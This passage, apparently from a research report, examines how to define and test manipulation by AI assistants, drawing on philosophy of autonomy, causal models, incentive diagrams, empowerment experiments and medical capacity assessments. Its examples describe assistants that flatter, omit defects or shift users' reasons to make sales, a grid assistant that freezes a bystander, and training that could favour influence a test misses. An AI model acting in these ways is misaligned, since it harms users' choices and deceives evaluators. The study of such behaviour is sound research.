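At first, only the fees and the horoscope would stop him, so his reactivity score is 2 out of 2 on his current reasons, 1 out of 2 on the reasons he would accept after reflection, and 1 out of 3 on the objective ones. Then an assistant convinces him that horoscopes predict nothing and summarises the survey for him. Now the fees and the rot would stop him, but the horoscope would not. If the tester keeps the same three lists, this helpful conversation halves his score on the first, from 100 to 50 percent, but doubles it on the second, from 50 to 100 percent, and on the third, from 33 to 67 percent.

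If another assistant then got Martin to worry about being poor at 75, only the objective score would rise. A follower of Williams would ask how the assistant did it, since thinking clearly about the facts would never have led Martin to that worry.

The reasons Martin currently holds are a poor standard because correcting a false belief would count as damage to his agency. Objective reasons avoid this problem, but the tester would have to declare him wrong about his own old age. The reasons he would accept after reflection seem the best default, although nobody can observe what he would think with full information and unlimited patience. The tester would have to estimate this, perhaps by giving similar buyers the survey and a quiet week to think it over without an assistant.

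Graff leaves the choice open so that followers of both Williams and Parfit can accept his account of autonomy. But a tester has to choose, because her list of reasons must either include poverty at 75 or omit it.

### Defining manipulation by its effect on reasoning

Raz remarks that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions, but this doesn't explain what counts as perverting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to be more exact. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulators intentionally use nonrational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin argues that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and that it need not bypass or subvert the person's rationality. For example, a swindler who shows forged accounts to a careful investor relies on her to reason well.

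Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. In 2025 he restated the idea as inducing a mistake, which also covers pressure that gets someone to act against her better judgement.

Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. A tester could easily miss the second kind of failure. If an assistant flattered Martin into thinking that old boats were beneath him, he would turn down the rotten one and would seem to be responding to the rot. The tester would discover the problem only if he also turned down a sound old boat.

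The Encyclopedia objects that there are many notions of a reason, including subjective, objective, moral and prudential ones, and that definitions like these are hard to evaluate without knowing which notion they use. Noggle's 1996 account partly avoids the problem by defining a manipulator as someone who tries to give others what he himself regards as false beliefs or unsuitable emotions, so the theorist doesn't need a list of good reasons. But this would not help someone testing an AI assistant unless the assistant has views about good reasons and the tester can find out what they are.

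Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition doesn't mention reasons. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both usually open. It is also fairly easy to test, since a researcher can ask people what influenced them and compare their answers with what actually did.

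Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is open. In a case he takes from Gorin, a man keeps offering drinks to a recovering alcoholic who is competing with him for a promotion, and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. In another case, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how such advertising works, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden by definition, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Victims would then be partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and governments might try to educate the public instead of restraining companies.

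Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person the reasons for doing it. By this definition many parents of small children are manipulators, but Klenk uses the word without implying blame and suspects that what they do is often permissible.

### Nudges, emotional appeals and selective facts

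A nudge is a subtle influence that someone deliberately adds to a situation to get people to choose better without forcing them, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level. The table compares this with a photograph of a diseased lung, shown to a smoker who already knows the risks, and with a sales assistant that tells Martin five true things in favour of the boat but leaves out the rot. The verdicts are rough because they rest on one-line versions of the definitions.

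| Manipulation is … | Fruit at eye level | Lung photograph | Rot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| perverting how someone decides (Raz) | Yes, if any nonrational influence counts | Yes, if any nonrational influence counts | Unclear |
| worsening deliberation by nonrational means (Hanna) | Only if diners deliberate worse | No | Unclear, as true facts are rational means |
| deliberately failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Probably | No | Yes |
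| inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Probably not | No, if the fear fits the danger | Yes |
| making someone fall short of her reasons (Renzo) | Yes, if the aim is for diners to take fruit without a good reason | No | Yes |
| hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if diners couldn't easily notice it | No | Yes |
| careless influence (Klenk) | Yes, if the manager cares only that it works | No, if the aim is to make the danger clear | Yes, if the seller cares only about the sale |

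Some defenders of nudges point out that the manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview still has no right to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* explains a nudge as a feature of the surroundings that triggers a disposition to decide by a particular mental shortcut. The worry is that this undermines the person's ability to reason well. A responsiveness test could show how much it does so in a given case by looking at diners who have a sufficient reason to avoid the fruit, such as an allergy. If they avoid it as reliably as they did when it was on the bottom shelf, the nudge has probably affected only people who had no strong reason either way.

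Some nudges would look worse under this test. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent of patients survive it than when told that 10 percent die. Both statements give the same fact, so a patient who would accept after hearing one and refuse after hearing the other isn't responding to a difference in her reasons.

Emotional appeals are harder to judge. The photograph gives the smoker no new information, so a definition that rules out every nonrational influence would exclude it, along with asking a child how she would feel if somebody hit her. Philosophers could avoid this by treating suitable emotions as part of good reasoning, but they would then have to say which emotions are suitable, which is close to the original question. A tester can at least check whether the emotion depends on the facts. If the smoker would calm down if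 he learned that his lungs were healthy and that he had been smoking a harmless herb, his fear is still responding to reasons.

If the assistant tells Martin five true things but leaves out the rot, he may reason without error and still make a bad purchase. This omission is easy to condemn because a rotten hull matters to anyone buying a boat. But every description leaves something out. Even a nutrition label omits taste, and may lead people to choose food for their health instead. To show that the assistant left out too much, the tester needs a list of what Martin should have heard. To write that list, she must again choose between his current, reflective and objective reasons.

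### Judging influence without an intention

Nearly all these definitions depend on what the influencer intends, or at least wants. Graff can't confidently attribute an intention to a site like Alice's, and even a company's open wish to maximise revenue doesn't show that it intends to manipulate people to get it. He therefore judges the influence by its predictable risk to users' autonomy. On his account, creating an avoidable risk is wrong, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. Nobody has to prove that a particular user lost autonomy, just as a company that exposes people to asbestos wrongs them whether or not they develop cancer.

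Graff's first condition for autonomy, the capacity to act for normative reasons, excludes people who can act only on subconscious impulses or mistaken reasons. It also explains why having desires that fit together, as in Frankfurt's theory, isn't enough for autonomy. For example, a "deferential wife", whose upbringing taught her to put her husband's wishes before her own, may have no inner conflict.

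The second condition, coherence with a person's commitments and plans, concerns the pattern of her choices. Alice can therefore go to one concert and still be learning French, and she can give up French if she does so knowingly.

Graff thinks influence can undermine each condition in two ways, though he admits the boundaries are blurred. A site can damage someone's ability to respond to reasons, for example by weakening her attention and memory, or it can leave the ability intact and give her falsehoods that look like reasons. It can also make her less able to stand by her plans, for example by lowering her self-esteem, or it can tempt her away from them when her mood makes her vulnerable. He cites an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, which said the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

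Being open with users doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose the site tells Alice that it is showing her concerts because she seems to want more active evenings, and on reflection she agrees. She is now responding to a real reason, but she may still never learn French. In another of Graff's cases, a man has decided, after long thought, to support the World Wildlife Fund. An acquaintance who knows this vividly describes starving children to him. The children's need is a good reason to give, but the acquaintance is making it harder for the man to keep to his considered decision.

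This last verdict seems to give too much weight to old plans. The man may have underestimated how bad the famine was, in which case a vivid description could be what he needed to understand it. Graff himself accepts that autonomous people revise their commitments in light of new insights.

Graff gives no clear-cut criteria for problematic influence because he doubts that anyone can define it that neatly. Instead, he names features that should cause alarm. Algorithms that learn to maximise clicks or time on a site do so whether or not they give users good reasons, and they can detect moods from signs that most people would miss, such as cursor movements. He grants that the alarm may be false in a particular case. He presents his examples as illustrations, not as comprehensive evidence that the harm occurs, and notes that research on social media and self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive. A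 tester can learn from him where to look, but she still has to choose which reasons count and what threshold to use.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* also argues that manipulation doesn't require intention. On its account, people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. A tester who adopted this view would need a theory of justice, which is at least as controversial as a list of reasons.

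### Are people's goals too changeable for any line?

Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that there is a principled line between counsel and manipulation. He is looking for goals that developers could safely give a future AI system modelled on the human brain, and would like "don't manipulate people" to be one of them. But he thinks people don't have settled long-term goals for an adviser to respect. They work out what they want as they go along, and what they hear affects what they come to want.

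Byrnes thinks the line between counsel and manipulation seems clear because people picture the will as a source of action with no causes of its own. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the act seems to come from his will, not yours. But everyone's wishes have earlier causes. An AI system that understood people well enough would see their deepest desires as predictable results of their biology and surroundings, including what it says to them. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't.

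Byrnes considers several ways to define the difference and finds problems with all of them. One is to compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but true information can also change what people want. Another is to require that the AI have no preference about what she ends up wanting. He thinks this would make the AI useless for explaining anything difficult, because a good teacher cares whether the student understands, and what people believe affects what they want. A more promising idea is to ask whether the AI moves her towards or away from what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. He isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, or that people would stay sane through it.

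The free will part of this argument does little to weaken reasons-responsiveness, since compatibilists developed the idea to describe a kind of control that doesn't require an uncaused will. The lie about the button stops you from recognising a reason not to press it, whatever caused your wishes. One reader made a similar reply to Byrnes, describing deception using only preferences and false beliefs. Many changes of mind also don't affect a person's deeper goals. Someone who learns that the bakery is closed changes her plan to go there but still wants bread. The argument is much stronger when an influence changes what a person ultimately cares about, as Beth's brainwashing did.

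Other replies accept that the line is vague and try to do without a sharp one. One reader pointed out that some cases are clear and that people can agree to let someone work on their motives, as they do with a therapist. Another answered that a fair number of clients later feel that their therapist or coach manipulated them. A third suggested leaving the line to human judgement by telling the AI to report anything its user might consider manipulative. The objection is that an AI whose goal is a world full of pink ponies could search through everything its user wouldn't call manipulation until it found something that made him want that world too. Byrnes similarly worries that an AI could gradually change the standards by which people judge it.

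Abram Demski's reply is the most useful one for a tester. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally trust their own future opinions. Exceptions include opinions they will have when they are drunk or after someone has gaslit them. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't accept that way of changing what they want. Demski calls changes of mind that people can trust in advance "legitimate". He admits that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and Byrnes finds the idea helpful but not precise enough for his purpose.

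Byrnes needs precision because a powerful AI system could exploit any gap in the definition it was built to follow. Someone who only wants to know which of two shopping assistants does more damage can tolerate some doubtful cases, as long as most are clear. But if a company trained its assistant to score well on the test, the training might favour forms of influence that the test fails to detect.

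### Disagreement or lost control?

A tester who decides which reasons count may mistake a person's disagreement with the tester for a loss of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with *Phishing for Phools* (2015), in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe sales practices they consider manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred manipulation from choices they found irrational, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

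Suppose a woman on a low wage spends $900 on a phone after talking to a shopping assistant. The tester has listed "it would use up her savings" as a sufficient reason not to buy it, so the tester records a failure. But the woman gets her shifts through an app that keeps crashing on her old phone, and the new one will pay for itself in two months. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong partly because it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who probably lack critical information. The tester isn't choosing for the woman, but is also an outsider and could easily misjudge the purchase because of missing information.

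Measuring the woman's reasons-responsiveness before and after the conversation removes some of the unfairness. If the loss of her savings wouldn't have stopped her beforehand either, it lowers both scores equally and the assistant gets no blame. But if it would have stopped her before the conversation and no longer would, the tester still has to judge whether it is a sufficient reason for her to stop after the conversation.

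The tester could instead let the woman list, before the conversation, which facts would be good enough reasons not to buy the phone, and later check whether those facts still stopped her. Nobody else would have to decide how much she should save.

Martin's list would have limits, because he would include the horoscope and might not think of hidden damage to the hull. The tester could bring his list closer to the reasons Williams had in mind by giving him accurate information and a few days to think before asking again. Following Demski, she could also ask him in advance which ways of changing his mind he would accept. He might accept new facts but not flattery or a countdown clock. If he later gave up a reason because of flattery, she would count that as a loss by his own standard.

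A more serious weakness is that other people may have shaped the reasons a person endorses. Daniel Dennett argued that influence isn't manipulative as long as it involves the person's rationality. *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* replies that the reasons a person endorses depend on many factors that can be manipulated. An AI assistant could be one of these factors. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that people who rely on AI to support their decisions in one area may unconsciously shift their values in that area, while their autonomy elsewhere stays intact. Someone whose assistant has managed her budget for two years might therefore list the reasons it taught her, which would make the assistant look harmless in the area where it had influenced her most.

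If the tester collects a user's list of reasons before she first uses the assistant, the assistant can't have shaped that list, but parents, advertisers or an earlier assistant may have. The tester could therefore report a second score, based on a few reasons that hardly anyone disputes, such as not losing one's home. A deferential wife, for example, might list only her husband's wishes, but the tester could still use the second score to check whether an assistant had made her more likely to sign a loan that could lead to her losing the house.

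## Can causal models tell who controls a choice?

A tester who can't settle which reasons ought to count might look instead at what caused the choice. In a causal graph, each thing that might matter is a variable, with arrows to the variables it directly affects. An intervention sets one variable to a new value from outside and lets the variables downstream respond as usual. On the interventionist theory of causation, which Judea Pearl developed in computer science and James Woodward in philosophy, one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second.

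Interventions can show whether a correlation is causal when observation alone doesn't. People who read long messages from a sales assistant may buy more, but perhaps only because keen buyers ask more questions and so get longer replies. If a researcher lengthens the messages for a random half of the users and they buy no more than the rest, the length wasn't causing the purchases.

### An assistant, its aim and a language course

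Suppose Sofia wants to learn Portuguese and asks a language school's assistant whether to take the $600 intensive course or the $90 evening class. A simple graph of the conversation is a chain of four variables:

the assistant's aim → what it says → Sofia's reasons → her choice

The aim is whichever course the school wants to sell. Sofia's reasons are the considerations she weighs, and they also depend on facts about her life, such as how much free time she has. The school currently wants to sell the intensive course, which takes 12 hours a week, and Sofia has 15 hours free.

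A helpful assistant tells Sofia accurately what each course involves, whichever course the school wants to sell. A manipulative one says whatever will sell the course the school favours, so it tells her an evening class would waste her gift for languages. She takes the intensive course in both cases. The researcher then intervenes twice. First he changes the school's aim, so that it wants to sell the evening class. Then he restores the original aim and gives Sofia 3 free hours instead of 15.

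| | Choice with the helpful assistant | Choice with the manipulative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Original situation | Intensive | Intensive |
| The school wants to sell the evening class | Intensive | Evening |
| Sofia has only 3 free hours | Evening | Intensive |

With the helpful assistant, her choice depends on her time and not on the school's wishes. With the manipulative one, it's the other way round, because when she mentions her 3 hours, the assistant tells her that busy people learn only under pressure.

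Changing the school's aim isn't enough by itself to test whether Sofia was manipulated. An honest advocate might promote the intensive course using only accurate and relevant facts, and would find equally good facts about the evening class if the school's aim changed. Sofia's choice might then follow the school's aim, but she would still turn down the intensive course if she had no time for it. Intervening on her reasons is therefore the better test of manipulation.

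The graph can also help show how the assistant made Sofia less responsive to her timetable. Suppose she has 3 free hours but the researcher replays the assistant's original message. If she now takes the evening class, the assistant had been keeping her choice the same by changing what it told her. If she doesn't, the flattery alone was enough to make her ignore her timetable.

All this depends on drawing the right arrows. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* criticises safety research that uses graphs in which no arrow points to people's intentions, as if nothing caused them. It proposes a graph with loops, in which AI systems shape the intentions they are supposed to serve. Sofia's chain has an arrow into her reasons, but her answers also affect what the assistant says next. A researcher could represent this by giving each turn of the conversation its own set of variables.

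### Which cause is the source?

With the manipulative assistant, both the school's aim and Sofia's decision cause her purchase. In response to the manipulation argument, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed in 2017 that the source of an action is whichever of its causes has the strongest causal relation to it. They held that a person can be fully free and responsible only if that source lies in her own psychology.

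Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, separate the proposal into two conditions, reliability and stability. A relation is more reliable if it correctly predicts the effect for a wider range of values of the cause while the circumstances stay the same. It is more stable if it holds across a wider range of circumstances. For example, a dimmer that gives a different brightness at every position is a more reliable cause of the light level than a plain switch, and it is stable if it works in any weather.

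Stability is meant to distinguish Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed to steal a wallet, from Bernie, an ordinary thief in a deterministic world. Bernie would steal the wallet whether or not it was raining, but not if a police officer appeared. Torek retells an example in which the thief's sister is about to phone with exciting news. The call would distract Bernie from stealing the wallet. Diana foresaw the call, so she arranged for Ernie to switch off his phone that morning. Her plan therefore predicts the theft across more circumstances than Ernie's own decision does, which makes her the source.

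Determinism alone doesn't produce a rival of this kind. Events before Bernie's birth guaranteed his theft, but only together with everything else that happened. In their later paper on prediction, Deery and Nahmias point out that, unlike a manipulator's plan, the ordinary development of a zygote doesn't ensure a particular decision across many possible circumstances. If Bernie's sister had phoned, he would have walked past the wallet, even though he developed from the same zygote. Bernie's own decision is therefore the most stable cause of the theft.

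The difference depends on whether Diana can ensure the result. If she merely hoped for a theft and got lucky, Deery and Nahmias would say Ernie can be responsible. Pereboom, who thinks a manipulator's intentions make no difference, would disagree.

Tierney and Glick object that the more reliable cause and the more stable cause can be different people's decisions. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on Thursday. Her decision is the more reliable cause, because she could have chosen many methods and days, and each choice predicts a different murder. The boss could decide only whether to hire someone and whom, but his decision is the more stable cause. An assassin killing for fun might stay at home with a cold, whereas one with orders would go to work, and if the hired assassin failed, the boss could hire another.

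Deery and Nahmias don't explain how to weigh the two, and Tierney and Glick find a problem with every way of doing it:

- If the source must come first on both, the murder has no source, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible.
- If coming first on either is enough, both are sources. But so is Ernie, whose decision is as reliable a cause of his theft as Diana's, and this removes the difference between him and Bernie.
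- If reliability decides, only the assassin is responsible, just because there are more ways to commit a murder than to order one.
- If stability decides, a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole may escape blame, because the pothole would have led to a crash in a wider range of conditions than his distraction would.
- If being a source is a matter of degree, the boss and the assassin can both be responsible. But Ernie's decision is then as much a source of his theft as Bernie's is of his.

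A defender might reply that the boss's order is one of the assassin's reasons, so it belongs to her side of the graph. Her decision would then be at least as stable a cause as his and a more reliable one, and the boss would escape responsibility. Tierney and Glick add that this reply is close to circular. The graph was supposed to show who is responsible, so a theory of responsibility shouldn't determine how to draw it. In their later paper, Deery and Nahmias stand by their 2017 view but don't discuss the boss and the assassin.

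Tierney and Glick conclude that stable causes show where an intervention would do the most good, which may not be where the blame lies. The best way to prevent the crash may be to fill the pothole. This limits the proposal as an account of responsibility, but someone who wants to protect an assistant's users has good reason to look for the best place to intervene.

The idea of a single source is less useful for this purpose. Suppose a manipulative assistant raises the share of people who take the intensive course from 10 to 15 percent. The assistant's aim then poorly predicts what any one person will do, while that person's own decision predicts it almost perfectly, so nearly every customer would count as the source of her purchase, just as nearly every customer passes Fischer and Ravizza's test.

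Torek points out that Diana's control also doesn't depend on how Ernie deliberates. If he had been thinking differently, she would have used his other motives to get him to commit the same theft. Ordinary influence can have this independence to a lesser degree, and a low reactivity score is a sign of it.

### What would the system gain by changing someone's mind?

Machine-learning researchers use similar graphs to study an AI system's incentives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node: decision nodes for the system's actions, structure nodes for the relevant facts about its surroundings, and utility nodes for what its training optimises.

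Tom Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to define two incentives. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can affect its own utility by affecting that variable. The diagram shows this as a path from the system's decision through the variable to its utility. A system has a response incentive to a variable if, under every best policy, it would act differently when that variable changed.

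Evans and Kasirzadeh applied such a diagram to a system that recommends posts. The posts a user sees today affect her state of mind tomorrow, which affects how she reacts to later posts. A system that optimises the total reward over time therefore has an incentive to make her easier to please. This incentive matters more over long periods, because thousands of recommendations might make someone addicted even though a single one can't.

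These incentives don't distinguish Sofia's two assistants. If the manipulative one earns a commission, its words affect its reward through her reasons, so it has an incentive to control them. An assistant whose reward depends on how much Portuguese she learns has the same incentive, because it has to get her onto the right course. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about a system that chooses maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe. Both assistants also have an incentive to respond to Sofia's free hours, the manipulative one to adjust its pitch and the other to give better advice. Because a response incentive concerns the system's responsiveness, it doesn't show whether Sofia is responsive too.

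An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee that a system will do so, since it may have too little data or ability. A language model can also learn manipulation without an incentive, by imitating novels and websites. Designers have proposed removing harmful incentives, for example by heavily penalising influence. They have also proposed hiding these incentives by training a system on a false model in which its outputs don't affect parts of the user's state.

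It can be hard to know what to put in the diagram, because the line between a user's beliefs and her preferences is blurred and an AI system may not represent the world in terms people would recognise. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody had yet applied influence diagrams to language models.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues used causal graphs to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. The manipulative assistant is an agent by this definition, because it would start to mention the long study hours if telling customers about them began to increase sales of the intensive course.

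This is the closest of the machine-learning definitions to reasons-responsiveness, because it also depends on what someone would do if the facts changed. Sofia counts as an agent if she would have chosen differently had the courses led to different results. But a severe addict who changes dealers whenever the supply moves would also count. The definition ignores how good a reason is and whether the person sees it as one. It also covers only reasons about an action's effects. If Sofia promised a friend that they would take the evening class together, the promise is a reason to take it even if breaking it would have no further consequences.

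### Four marks of AI manipulation

Carroll and colleagues propose that a definition of AI manipulation could draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine the four into a finished definition, because each is difficult to measure or justify.

They use "intent" to mean that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve some objective, which implies nothing about whether it has a mind. Hal Ashton's basic version, inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Checking these conditions usually requires access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which are hard to find inside a language model. But without a condition on intent, a system trying actions at random would count as manipulative after one unlucky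 attempt. Kenton's definition of an agent may help identify intent. If a user learned to resist flattery and the assistant switched to appealing to guilt, its influence would look planned.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that if she is aware, the system is persuading her when she agrees and coercing her when she doesn't. These two categories don't seem to cover every case. The man who openly plies a recovering alcoholic with drinks isn't persuading her in this sense, since she doesn't want to relapse, but he isn't coercing her either. Covertness is also hard to test, because asking people whether an assistant changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

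Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Choosing the baseline is again difficult. If people are compared with their earlier selves, every change would count as harmful, even learning something from the news. Some researchers try to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but "without the system" could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. Others let designers specify a "delicate state", such as the user's moods or beliefs, that the system should have no incentive to change, though someone still has to decide what that state includes.

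The marks come closest to reasons in an earlier definition by Kenton and colleagues, which counts bypassed deliberation as one form of harm. They acknowledge that this definition might also condemn a story that plays on people's emotions. Harm and loss of responsiveness can each occur without the other. If flattery got Sofia to take the intensive course when she had only 3 free hours, and she then lost her job and had plenty of time to study, she might end up better off for having met the assistant. Her choice would still have ignored a sufficient reason against it.

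### Does the effect explain the influence?

Pepp and colleagues have tried to define manipulation without using intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) presents their view with an invented case. An Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and it measures interest by how long they watch. After training, it shows users of all political views extremist videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are horrified, but both keep watching. The engineer intended none of this, yet the algorithm seems to be manipulating people.

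An influence can bypass a person's rational decision-making without being manipulative. Suppose Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning without manipulating him.

Pepp and colleagues therefore add that the influence must tend to bypass people's rational decision-making, and that this tendency must partly explain why the influence is there. The algorithm shows extremist videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally choose to. But the stranger's face isn't there because of its effect on Daniel. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* defends the related view that online influence can be non-accidental because of its function, even if nobody intends it.

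The condition also explains how the site that sold Alice concert tickets differs from her friend Brandon, whose message reached her at the same low moment. The site showed her the advertisement because people in her mood tend to click on it, whereas Brandon would have written to her anyway. A tester would therefore benefit from using the condition alongside a responsiveness score.

To apply the condition, a tester needs to know how the behaviour arose. She could train two copies of a system, one with a reward for keeping users in the conversation and one without. If only the rewarded copy tries to keep people talking after they say goodbye, the behaviour's effect on users helps explain why it arose. Imitation is a harder case, since a language model might flatter users because its training data contain a lot of flattery, and not because flattery worked on anyone it talked to. The tester would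 then have to decide whether it matters that human writers flattered people because it works.

### Measuring control without reasons

Empowerment measures how far a person's actions can affect what happens next. It is the mutual information between her actions and the states that follow, which is how much an observer can learn about the outcome by knowing what she did. Suppose a woman picks one of four doors at random and each leads to a different room. An observer who knows which door she picked also knows which room she is in, which is 2 bits of information. If a robot has moved the furniture so that every door leads to the same corridor, her choice doesn't affect where she ends up and her empowerment is 0.

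Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used empowerment to study how an assistant affects people it isn't serving. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid, with walls and boxes in the way. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal, which moved each time they reached it. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, rewarding one version for increasing the user's empowerment and the other for working out her goal and helping her reach it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if her empowerment over the whole episode was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

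They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for serving the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

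The reward made a significant difference only for the two more capable assistants. The goal-serving assistant froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect it treated her movements as noise. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left her there because freeing her didn't help the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant for the empowerment of both the user and the bystander. Across 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, the joint version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goals less often. The grid is far simpler than an office or a home, and the simulated bystander never learned to adapt.

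Empowerment is a better test of the condition on options than of the condition on reasons. It would detect an assistant that blocks a person's path, even if she responds perfectly to the reasons that remain. It can also detect harm to people who never used the assistant, which a test of the user's responsiveness would miss.

But someone can keep all his options and respond badly to reasons. Suppose Omar can move his retirement savings among 32 funds at any time without a fee. For years he has kept them in one cheap, safe fund. Eight of ten sufficient reasons to move them, such as a rise in charges, would have persuaded him. Then an investment assistant spends six months praising his instincts. Now he buys a different fund every month on a hunch, and only two of the ten reasons would affect what he does. He ignores charges, risk and the fact that he retires in three years.

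Omar can still reach all 32 funds, so his maximum empowerment is still 5 bits. Yang and colleagues' version of the measure gives an even stranger result because it depends on how people actually behave. Omar scored 0 bits while he always made the same choice, because his actions carried no information. If he now picks among the 32 funds at random, he scores 5 bits, a large gain in empowerment over the same six months in which his reactivity score fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

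In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply a different measure to collective decisions. They use social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

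Suppose a hospital committee of five people decides by majority which equipment to buy. Any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems take over two seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. Their model also includes human disenfranchisement, which would occur if the hospital cut the committee to three people, and AI agenda control, in which an AI system affects which proposals the members see. The erosion of human control ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

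A minimum of that kind wouldn't ensure that the people in the coalition respond to reasons. The hospital could keep all five human members and show them every proposal, and they might still approve whatever an AI-written summary praised, even though each minimal coalition would include as many humans as before. A tester could check whether the members were still weighing the proposals by running a practice vote in which some of them read that a new scanner is too heavy for the hospital's floor, and seeing whether they vote against it.

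## Has responsiveness been turned into a working test before?

Doctors regularly have to judge whether a patient is able to choose her own treatment. She may be confused, depressed or delusional, or she may just want something her doctor thinks unwise. In England and the United States, an adult with this ability, called decision-making capacity, can refuse treatment even if the refusal will kill her. The doctor therefore has to work out whether the patient has lost the ability to decide or just disagrees with him, and the same difficulty arises in testing AI influence.

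### Can this patient decide?

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso sorted the standards US courts used into four abilities. Suppose a doctor offers a patient, Ruth, an operation to open a blocked artery.

- Understanding means grasping the facts. Ruth can explain in her own words what the surgeon would do and what might go wrong.
- Appreciation means accepting that the facts apply to her. She would fail if she could explain heart disease perfectly but insisted that the scan showed somebody else's heart.
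- Reasoning means comparing the options by what matters to her, such as living longer or staying out of hospital.
- Expressing a choice means telling the doctor what she wants, and not changing her mind every few minutes.

Ruth can do all of this and still refuse. In an English case from the 1990s, a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot, although a surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15 percent. He also falsely believed that he had had a great career in medicine. The judge found that he had understood, believed and weighed what the doctors told him about his foot, so he was entitled to refuse.

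In 1997, Grisso, Appelbaum and Carolyn Hill-Fotouhi published an interview that assesses the four abilities, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. It takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer tells the patient about her illness and the proposed treatment, asks her to repeat the information in her own words, and asks whether she has any reason to doubt that it applies to her. The patient then makes a treatment choice and explains why. The interviewer rates her answers 0, 1 or 2 and combines the ratings into four scores.

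| Part of the interview | Points | Place in reasons-responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0–6 | Receptivity: she knows the fact |
| Appreciation | 0–4 | Receptivity: she sees that it bears on her own choice |
| Reasoning | 0–8 | The step from recognising reasons to choosing |
| Expressing a choice | 0–2 | Needed for reactivity, but doesn't demonstrate it |

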